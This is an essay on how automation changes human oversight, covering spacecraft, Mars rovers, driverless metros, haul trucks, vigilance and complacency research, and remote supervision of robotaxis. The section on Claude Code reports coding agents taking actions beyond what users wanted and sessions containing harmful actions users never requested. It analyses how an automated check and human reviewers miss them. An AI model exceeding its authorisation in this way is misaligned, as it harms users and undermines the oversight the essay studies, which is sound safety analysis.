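Pilots had flown a jet-powered version of Buran extensively in the atmosphere, so crewed flights contributed even to this uncrewed spacecraft. Its designers said automatic control would make it safer and give cosmonauts more time for research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elated Soviets May Plan Earlier Manned Shuttle Flight*. Buran never flew again, so nobody found out whether cosmonauts would have let the automatic controls land it.

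### Driving on Mars

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to get there. Somebody steering a rover by joystick from Earth would see a rock 12.5 minutes late, and the command to stop would take another 12.5 minutes to arrive. Perseverance covers about 93 metres an hour when it drives itself, so it would travel 39 metres in those 25 minutes. If it stopped every 15 metres to wait for instructions, its average speed would fall to about 26 metres an hour.

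Human planners instead send the rover a route, with waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the mission. They also mark areas to avoid. The rover's software then looks up to 15 metres ahead, checks the height of the ground under each wheel and chooses a path, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025).

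Rovers that face the same delay can differ greatly in how much they drive themselves. Curiosity had driven only about 6% of its distance autonomously and relied mostly on human instructions for the rest, while Perseverance had driven about 90% autonomously, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) partly credits the improvement to Perseverance's second processor and a chip that speeds up its image processing. The 90% figure must use a broad definition of autonomous driving, because the same paper puts 75% of the distance in the standard autonomous mode and 23% on paths that the rover followed as sent. Even so, the difference between the rovers is large. The delay meant that nobody could take over either rover in time, but how much each could decide for itself depended largely on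 its computers.

Machines have begun to do some of the planning too. In December 2025 Anthropic's Claude chose the waypoints for two drives totalling 456 metres, and engineers checked the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them. As many as 60 engineers have worked on operating Perseverance, which supports Mindell's claim that its autonomy hasn't removed the people.

### Trains on a closed track

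Railway engineers grade automation from 0 to 4. At grade 0 a driver runs the train by sight, and at grade 1 equipment brakes the train if the driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast. A grade 2 train runs between stations and stops by itself, but a driver in the cab usually works the doors and watches the track. Grade 3 replaces the driver with an attendant elsewhere on the train, and grade 4 needs no staff aboard. Unlike SAE International's levels for cars, these grades depend partly on where the staff are.

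Paris began experimenting with automatic trains in the 1950s, and London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves while an operator supervised from the cab. The first driverless metro line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, according to Railway Technology. So for trains, steps 1 and 2 happened with a driver present, but step 3 came on a newly built line.

A metro can run without a driver because its builders have removed most of the hazards a driver would watch for. Tunnels and fences keep out cars, and many driverless lines have platform-edge doors to keep people off the track. The signalling system keeps trains apart and stops them if something fails. A stopped train is usually safe, although staff must be able to reach it if there is a fire. Drivers are also a limited safeguard, because in a curved tunnel they often can't see far enough ahead to stop in time. A train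 travelling at 70 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs about 190 metres to stop.

About 115 of the world's 831 metro lines were driverless at the end of 2023, judging by the percentages in *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) from UITP, the international association for public transport. They ran in 60 cities and totalled 2,279 kilometres, up from 205 in 2000. Riyadh added six lines in 2025, bringing the number to at least 120 or so, and China has opened more. The length depends on what counts as a metro, and another study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger found only 1,686 kilometres in 2023, according to Trackopedia's *Latest news on railway lines, railway infrastructure, track technology*.

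Converting an old line takes much longer than opening a driverless one. Paris opened Line 14 without drivers in 1998. Line 4 was already at grade 2 when work on its conversion began in 2016, and the last drivers left in December 2023. For the final 15 months, trains with and without drivers shared the track. Operators have to install new signalling and platform doors while the line stays open, and a metro that runs 20 hours a day leaves only a short time at night for work and testing. Operators also have to find something for the drivers to do. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, from a company that runs such lines, suggests moving them into supervision, maintenance or customer service, or to other lines, and offering older staff a route to retirement.

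### Trucks and trains that carry ore

A mine owner controls who enters the site, can map every road and can put a transmitter on every vehicle. Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, had driverless haul trucks in regular service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, years before anyone offered driverless taxi rides in a city.

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) reports 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. The count includes trucks that are equipped for autonomy but may still have drivers. China had only 562 two years earlier, according to Mining Technology. Australia started much sooner, and Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* reports an estimate that well over 10% of haul trucks there are autonomous or ready to be. Closed sites make driverless trucks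 possible, but they aren't worthwhile for every mine, and only about 4% of trucks, surface drills and underground loaders across the world's mines were autonomous, ready for autonomy or remotely operated.

The mining company Rio Tinto automated an existing railway in Western Australia, where it had about 200 locomotives. Its ore trains ran automatically with drivers aboard in 2017, and one made the first delivery without a driver in July 2018. Controllers monitored it from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

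A truck that works around the clock needs four drivers on 42-hour weeks, so 5,684 trucks would need about 23,000 drivers. That is an upper limit on the driving jobs replaced, because some of the trucks still have drivers and others went to new mines that never hired any. Companies have retrained some drivers as controllers or maintenance workers, and people still drive the graders and water carts on many sites. But mining companies publicise retraining more readily than job losses, so it is hard to tell how many drivers found new work.

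### Conditions that predict the order better

| Function | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a course under water, without a cable | 1960s in research vehicles | Skipped | On entering service |
| Landing a winged spacecraft | By 1988 | Never on the Shuttle | 1988, on Buran's only orbital flight |
| Driving around obstacles on Mars | By 2004 | Skipped | On entering service |
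| Driving a metro train | 1950s, in experiments | 1968 | 1981 |
| Driving an ore train | By 2017 | 2017 | 2018 |
| Driving a haul truck | 1990s, in trials | Mostly skipped | 2008 |

Whether a person is aboard does little to predict when autonomy arrives in these vehicles. Automatic driving matured on trains with a person aboard, but spacecraft flew automatically before they carried anyone. Other conditions better predict when vehicles stop relying on a human fallback, though each has exceptions.

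| Condition | Expected effect on step 3 | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed site | Earlier | Metros, ore trains, haul trucks | Robotaxis on ordinary streets |
| Long delay or poor link | Earlier | Torpedoes, free-swimming submersibles, Mars rovers | Piloted attack drones, which switched to fibre-optic cable |
| New construction | Earlier | Paris Line 14, the Global Hawk | Rio Tinto's railway, which it converted |
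| Occupants at risk | Later | Airliners, Apollo, the Shuttle | Driverless metros |

The metro is the most informative exception, because a driverless train may carry hundreds of people. Danger to the occupants seems to delay step 3 mainly when the machine can't stop safely, as with an airliner or a lunar lander, whereas a train nearly always can. Shipping looks similar so far, though it wasn't used to choose these conditions. The National Academies' *The Power and Promise of Advanced Automation and Autonomy* (2026) finds that higher levels of autonomy are arriving first in simpler uses, such as slow vessels on fixed routes close to shore.

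### How much can a dozen cases show?

Mindell told MIT News that he wasn't arguing from first principles, because "there are 40 years’ worth of examples". But his main examples come from the deep sea, aviation, war and space, where surroundings are hard to control and stopping is often dangerous. Driverless metros had been carrying passengers for 34 years when his book came out. He could point to their control rooms, but the trains still ran without drivers.

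The conditions in the table have a similar weakness, since it is easy to find a pattern once the outcomes are known. A condition that has nothing to do with the order, and has a 50% chance of matching each case, would still match at least seven cases out of eight about 3.5% of the time. Someone who tried ten unrelated conditions like this would have a 30% chance of finding at least one that matched so well. The cases also aren't independent, since Google hired its first engineers from the desert races and Buran's designers could look at the Shuttle.

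Comparisons within one industry are more convincing because the task stays nearly the same. Lines 4 and 14 belong to the same Paris network, and Curiosity and Perseverance face the same delay. The Shuttle and Buran were alike in most of these conditions, yet their designers made opposite choices about landing, so institutions and politics must account for some of the order. Metros offer the best chance of a proper test because UITP counts every line, including the roughly 716 that aren't driverless. A researcher could use that count to check whether new construction predicts step 3 without having to select cases.

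## Does a person beside the automation keep checking it?

A person who can take over within seconds is useful only if they notice that something is wrong and still know what to do about it. Airliners, driver assistance and attended coding sessions all depend on this to some degree. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in the early 1980s why this arrangement would often fail.

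Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who think of operators as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, which are often rare and difficult, and loses the everyday work that would have been practice for them. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an experienced operator could move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner would overshoot one way and then the other. After a long time just watching a computer do this, an expert may become a beginner again. They then have to take over when something has already failed, which takes more skill than usual.

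Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to prepare. Monitoring is difficult too. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, an operator told to check each decision as it happens has been given what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

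Psychologists have since studied several problems that can look alike to an observer. Attention to a dull display fades within minutes, and a rest restores it. Automation complacency can affect someone who is wide awake but has learned that the machine is usually right. Skills fade over months or years, and a person who has lost them may notice a fault at once but still handle it badly.

### Half an hour at the clock

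During the Second World War, British aircrews searched for German submarines by watching radar screens for hours. The longer they watched, the more submarines they missed, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Research Council report. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved one step around a blank dial every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to report each jump. Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and kept falling slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

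Shalev notes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break completely restored the watchers' performance. A telephone message urging them to try harder also improved it sharply, but warning them about a period of special danger had no effect. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of such research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) treat the telephone call as a useful interruption, because urging people to pay attention had no effect by itself. Telling watchers how well they were doing also helped.

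Researchers still disagree about why watchers correctly report fewer signals over time. A watcher may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or may demand stronger evidence before reporting one. If watchers demand stronger evidence, false alarms should fall along with correct reports, and many studies have found that they do. But both also fall when a watcher looks away or daydreams, so it is hard to tell inattention from the other two explanations.

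A 10% decline is much smaller than Bainbridge implied by concluding that nobody can watch effectively for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour. But Mackworth's signals were frequent compared with the failures of a good autopilot, and rare signals are harder to detect. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people watched a screen in blocks of 110 seconds. The share of targets they missed fell with practice from 29% to about 17% when each block contained 16 targets, but rose from 40% to as much as 76% when each block contained only two. The figures for the two-target blocks are rough because they rest on so few targets, but the miss rates clearly moved in opposite directions.

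### Trusting a machine that is usually right

People beside automation usually have other work, which gives them a reason to look away from it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the program missed. The program's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

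After about 20 minutes, people with the constant program were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changeable one. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very well with either program. So they could see the failures but stopped looking for them when they had other tasks and the program seemed predictable. Half-hour sessions can't show how people behave after a year with a machine that has never failed, though their complacency is unlikely to be weaker.

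Checking less can also be a sensible use of time. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a coding agent's commands is dangerous and that reading a command carefully takes ten seconds. Even a developer who never misses a dangerous command spends about 2.8 hours reading for each one they catch. That is worth it if the command would have deleted a company's customer records, but not if it would have wasted ten minutes. The developer has to decide how carefully to read before knowing what the command would do.

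Bainbridge had already warned against deliberately adding failures to automation, because operators would stop trusting the system. The experiment might otherwise suggest making automation less predictable to keep people alert.

### Drivers and the reminder

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, has studied how people get used to driver assistance on ordinary roads. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and recorded how often they handled electronic devices or took their hands off the wheel.

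After a month, the drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show these signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Some of that difference probably arises because drivers tend to switch the system on when the road is easy.

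Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) extended this work to three groups of volunteers in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. All three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist. CleanTechnica's *IIHS Study Highlights Risk Of Using Driver Assistance Technology* (2024) reports that one group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system and was about as likely to do other things in the first two weeks as in the last two. Those drivers stopped watching before they had a month of good experience with the system.

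Carmakers try to prevent this with driver monitoring, which warns drivers when it detects no signs of attention. In a separate IIHS study, 14 people who had never used driver assistance drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, Roy reported for Reuters. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly kept the warnings from escalating.

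The warnings therefore got drivers to touch the wheel, which should limit how long anyone can ignore the car completely. But many drivers learned the interval between reminders and did other things in the meantime, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that drivers will just nudge the wheel if they are trained to think that counts as paying attention.

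A camera that follows the driver's eyes comes closer to measuring attention, because it can detect someone looking down at a phone. The Volvo and Tesla trials didn't compare cameras with steering-wheel reminders, so they don't show how much better a camera would be. A camera would still have trouble detecting someone who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Bainbridge described the same difficulty with making plant operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

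### Which flying skills fade

Airline pilots have used automation long enough to show how it affects their skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand while a display showed them how to move the controls, and then by hand using only the basic instruments.

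Most of the 16 pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, although only two said they ever practised with all the automation off. They did worst with part of the automation on. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the guidance display and automatic throttle, but in only two of 32 without them. Because similar speed errors had occurred earlier in the flight, Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots didn't fully understand the automatic throttle when they used it without the autopilot.

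The pilots had more trouble with the thinking the flight computer normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map or deciding what to do next. They missed five of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and those five errors averaged 4,686 feet. They also had difficulty recognising failed instruments after the experimenters secretly turned off the warnings. All had learned the older method of navigation thoroughly, but none had practised it recently.

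An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when they followed the guidance display by hand, and 7% when they used only the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more under automation also did worse at the thinking tasks. Following the computer's work may help pilots retain their knowledge, but pilots who know more may also find it easier to stay interested.

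The study had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so we can't tell exactly how much skill its pilots lost because of automation. The pattern does match a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying altogether for four months kept most of their physical skill but forgot procedures. An airline that wants its crews to take over well when automation fails should therefore have them practise navigating and diagnosing faults without the computer, as well as steering.

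### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic justified making auto mode's AI check the default in Claude Code partly with an experiment on how well people review an agent's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands.

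| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers did worse on the commands that the automated check missed, where a second opinion mattered most. They refused only six of the 116 commands the check allowed, or 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the check's, we would expect them to have caught about 16 of the 116. As with autopilot channels that share a fault, a second safeguard adds little if it misses the same things as the first. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89% for the check alone.

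Detection also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's detection rate stayed steady. The drop looks like fading attention or growing complacency, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed the command, because even those who saw it early approved it about 83% of the time.

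The testers were working in an artificial environment, on code that wasn't theirs, and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose command might delete a real database might be more careful. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this study, so the check's catch rate alone doesn't show how well it distinguishes harmful commands from harmless ones.

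An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fills part of that gap. In 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's employees, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

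Anthropic's August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if a careful person with a lot at stake does far better than the average tester. The experiment didn't measure whether one does.

The company also has some evidence from ordinary use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it is a poor guide to how often such harm happens overall.

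### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier post. Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The experiment is better evidence because the right answer there was always to refuse.

The same users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users see it while they are still thinking about the task. A command may be a line of code that makes sense only to someone who has followed the previous 20. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as changing their minds about what they want, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure how much more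 carefully they read plans. Still, an agent that asks for approval once, when the user has an opinion, will probably get a more considered answer than one that asks 50 times.

Other evidence shows people can monitor automation well. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than newer users do, although The Decoder considered the difference too small to mean much. Flight crews handle many small problems that never become accidents. In the simulator study, the few pilots who drifted off the approach path while flying by hand noticed quickly and broke off the landing immediately.

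Pilots in that position can notice an error sooner than a developer approving commands. When the aircraft drifts off its path, a needle moves on an instrument the pilot is already using to fly, but a developer who approves a bad command may see nothing unusual until much later. Bainbridge cited research showing that people in manual control often correct their own mistakes within seconds because they see the effects, whereas people who set up automatic equipment can make the same mistakes without noticing.

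### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper published in August, that supervising AI agents makes people worse at it over time. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while also acting as the agent's safety inspector, and the agent produces more plans, commands and explanations than anyone can read. The user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The user also gets less practice at the work itself, and so becomes less able to recognise when the agent has done it badly.

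Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that Bainbridge's plants didn't have, because their controllers didn't learn from operators' approval. Companies often train AI systems on what people approve. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents that write more confident and skimmable summaries, which users then check even less. This loop is still a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

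Their evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. It includes developers' accounts of their own boredom, research on older automation, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of it measures whether the same people catch fewer errors after months of supervising coding agents. "Degrades" also covers both temporary and lasting effects. Mackworth's watchers recovered after half an hour, but a short break won't help a developer who has forgotten how a program works.

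Mitchell and colleagues suggest different remedies for tired and complacent reviewers. For tired ones, they suggest enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. For complacent ones, they suggest having them record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and grouping related actions so they can judge a whole piece of work at once. They also suggest that people regularly do the job without AI to preserve their skill. Finally, they suggest that organisations stop rewarding reviewers for the amount of work they approve, and give the reviewing to someone who doesn't benefit from quick approval.

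If Anthropic's figures for early and late prompts reflect fatigue, a well-timed break might raise detection of dangerous commands from 5% back to 17%, but users would still approve most of them. Asking for fewer and more meaningful decisions seems more promising, given how often users reject plans. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement. This partly matches Anthropic's approach, though Anthropic's check also tries to judge what the user meant to allow.

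Another of their proposals is to routinely plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them, much like the 1,053-tester experiment. This could give reviewers practice as well as test them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a company plants a fake one in every 100, reviewers will meet 11 suspicious commands in 1,000 instead of one, and people detect frequent signals better than rare ones. The company would have to tell reviewers afterwards which errors it had planted, to avoid the loss of trust that Bainbridge feared. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, as the Tesla drivers did.

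Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. They think clearer explanations from the agent would help but not be enough, because explanations can be wrong and a tired user may not read them closely.

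Some users may also dislike the remedies. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely on the machine too much, and a company that adopted agents to save time may not want its developers to use some of that time writing code by hand. Aviation deals with this partly through regulation. American pilots who go six months without instrument flying lose the right to fly by instruments until they have practised again. Developers can approve an agent's work even if they haven't written any code in years.

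## Is a distant supervisor better placed to oversee?

People beside a machine that usually works tend to stop checking it. A supervisor in a control room can work a fixed shift, help more than one machine and avoid injury in a crash, but sees only what the sensors send. Whether moving the supervisor there improves oversight depends mainly on what the supervisor has to do.

### Steering, watching and answering

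Remote staff may steer a machine, watch it while it works, or wait until it requests help.

| Form of oversight | What the person has to do | Example | What the person is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steer one machine without a break | A Predator flown by stick | Anything outside the camera's view |
| Continuous watching | Look for trouble in machines that seem to be working | Supervisors of parcel drones | Rare faults, because attention fades |
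| Help on request | Understand an unfamiliar scene in seconds and answer a question | Waymo's remote assistants | Faults that the machine doesn't detect |

Help on request avoids much of the problem that Mackworth and Bainbridge described, because nobody has to stare at a screen waiting for something rare. It also requires a machine that can stay safe until someone responds. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to pull off the road safely if no assistant responds, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

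A machine that has to request help must first detect that it has a problem. A car that classifies a flooded road as merely wet won't send a request. Suppose a fleet meets 100 dangerous situations, the cars recognise 95 of them, and remote assistants resolve 98% of those. About seven remain unresolved, and better assistants could resolve only about two of them, because the cars never asked for help in the other five.

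Engineers can make the cars request help more readily, but that requires more staff, and most of the extra requests will have an obvious answer. Assistants who routinely say yes may become as careless as the developers who approve nearly every command.

Passengers and police can call the company to report some of the faults that a car misses. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of a later bill, *SB 1246* (2026). A call can help when a car is blocking a fire engine, but it is too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

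### What drone crews show about watching

Watching from a distance is still boring. In a 2013 experiment by Mary Cummings and colleagues at MIT, people supervised a group of simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. But by looking back at the screen at intervals, the second-best performer scored only 1% below the best despite being distracted for nearly a third of the session.

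Checking a system intermittently works if problems can wait until the next check. A supervisor can often leave a drone circling at 20,000 feet unwatched for a minute, but not a car approaching a cyclist.

Drone crews also get tired, even when they work in an office and sleep at home. In the 2000s Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force physician, and his colleagues surveyed Predator crews on rotating shifts and found widespread fatigue. A drone can stay airborne longer than any one crew can work, so crews have to work in shifts, including at night.

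Remote crews also miss physical cues, such as the jolt of turbulence. Air Force researchers tried to replace that jolt by shaking the control stick when a simulated drone hit rough air. Pilots then rated their awareness of the situation higher, but only when the turbulence came far from the runway, and they didn't land any more accurately.

On long flights, a fresh crew can replace a tired one, but the new crew has to learn the situation and set its controls to match the aircraft. Williams, who studied drone accidents for the American aviation regulator, described a Predator that crashed during such a handover because the crew did the checklist out of order and switched off both the engine and the stability system.

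### How many machines can one person manage?

The standard estimate, which the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed in 2003 for people controlling robots, is:

machines per person = (time a machine can be left alone + time it needs attention) ÷ time it needs attention

Suppose a delivery robot can drive on its own for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help from a remote supervisor. While it drives, the supervisor can help nine other robots for a minute each, so one person can supervise an estimated (9 + 1) ÷ 1 = 10 robots.

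This works only if the robots take turns. Sometimes two will need help at once, and one will have to wait. If the nine minutes and one minute are averages of exponentially distributed times, a person with ten robots is busy 83% of the time, and each robot waits about two minutes for help. With five robots, the wait falls to about half a minute and the person is busy slightly less than half the time. Ten is therefore an upper limit, and a sensible number depends on how long a robot can safely wait.

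Sharing the work greatly shortens waits. If 70 people jointly looked after 700 of these robots, still ten per person, the average wait would fall below 20 seconds, but the staff would have almost no time to rest between requests.

People also take time to notice that a machine needs them. Cummings and Paul Mitchell found in 2008 that accounting for the time drones spend waiting for an operator cut the predicted number one person could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of what was happening. Even for highly automated drones that needed people only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

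Experiments give different limits for different jobs. In a missile-control simulation by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, people who redirected missiles in flight did noticeably worse with 16 missiles than with 12. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, Bogg and Birrell found that one person watching automated cars did best with five to seven and could cope with up to nine for a short time. With only three cars, people tended to mistake normal driving for a fault and step in unnecessarily.

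### Waymo's 43 cars per assistant

In February 2026 Waymo had over 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or about 43 cars per assistant. That is several times what Bogg and Birrell would recommend, but Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars. Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, explained in Waymo's reply to Senator Edward Markey that when a car sends a request, an available assistant answers it, usually within seconds, then returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from any car.

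The requests range from checking whether a passenger left the car dirty to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the advice. In one example, a car waited before taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car usually resolves the question itself before anyone answers.

The ratio of 43 to one is hard to interpret without knowing how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes. By the standard estimate, if an answer takes 30 seconds, a car has to operate without help for an average of at least 21 minutes between requests. If an answer takes five minutes, that average rises to at least three and a half hours.

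A rough estimate suggests the assistants do much more than help stopped cars. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. If they stopped for help about once every 200 miles, they made about 20,000 stops a week, or 120 an hour. At 30 seconds each, one person could nearly handle them all if they came one at a time. The other 69 must be answering requests from moving cars, doing other jobs or waiting for busier periods.

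Busy periods matter because one event can trigger many requests at once. When a blackout hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. If 70 assistants were on duty, that was about 23 stops each, on top of their usual work. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

Past request rates may also be a poor guide to new cities. As the service spreads, Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no prepared response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

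### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. His office compared the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | One-way link delay, in milliseconds | Where the staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
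| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from the Philippines | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, though a few can prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph |
| Zoox | At worst 333 | United States | No |

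None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests was "not material" because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection to counting every request, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan. That figure would largely avoid the problem, and Waymo withheld it too. May Mobility said that companies' figures aren't comparable because nobody has standardised them, which is a good reason to agree on a definition.

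Markey's report treats the differences in delay as a serious risk, but the evidence is weak. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. A car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres in the extra tenth of a second that a signal takes to reach the Philippines, and 13 metres for every second the assistant spends looking at the picture. If a car needed the answer in time to avoid a collision, American staff would also be too slow.

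Location may matter more for how well assistants know the road rules. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and must hold a driving licence from there, not an American one. Waymo says that it trains them in the road rules where its cars operate and that only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. Markey doesn't consider a foreign licence a substitute for an American one. The California committee's analysts thought remote assistants shouldn't need an American licence, because they don't drive. But an assistant who only gives advice still has to know what the rules allow, and a test on those rules would check that knowledge more directly than a licence or location requirement would.

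A Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information, although all seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

Tesla was the only company to say that its staff can drive a car remotely. They answer requests from the car or its passengers, and can nudge a car a short distance or change its route. As a last resort, they can take direct control, but only from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Tesla says an employee or a first responder would otherwise have to go and move the car. At 10 mph, a car travels 2.2 metres during a half-second delay, so the speed limit makes the remote connection's weaknesses tolerable. Waymo built its 2 mph tool for a similar purpose, to get a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road, but had used it only in training.

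Remote driving gives Tesla's staff more power to correct a stuck car, and more ways to make a mistake. It doesn't help with faults the car fails to detect, because staff can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them a request.

### Should the law set a ratio?

Under trial guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in December 2023, a company running fully driverless taxis needs at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. At that ratio, 3,000 cars on the road at once would need at least 1,000 people on duty, compared with Waymo's 70.

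California considered the same ratio in a bill by State Senator Dave Cortese. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* called it arbitrary and objected that the bill treated remote drivers and people who only advise as if they did the same job. The bill later specified one person for every five cars. The committee's analysts mentioned Bogg and Birrell's result in discussing this, but the experiment involved watching cars continuously, which Waymo's assistants don't do.

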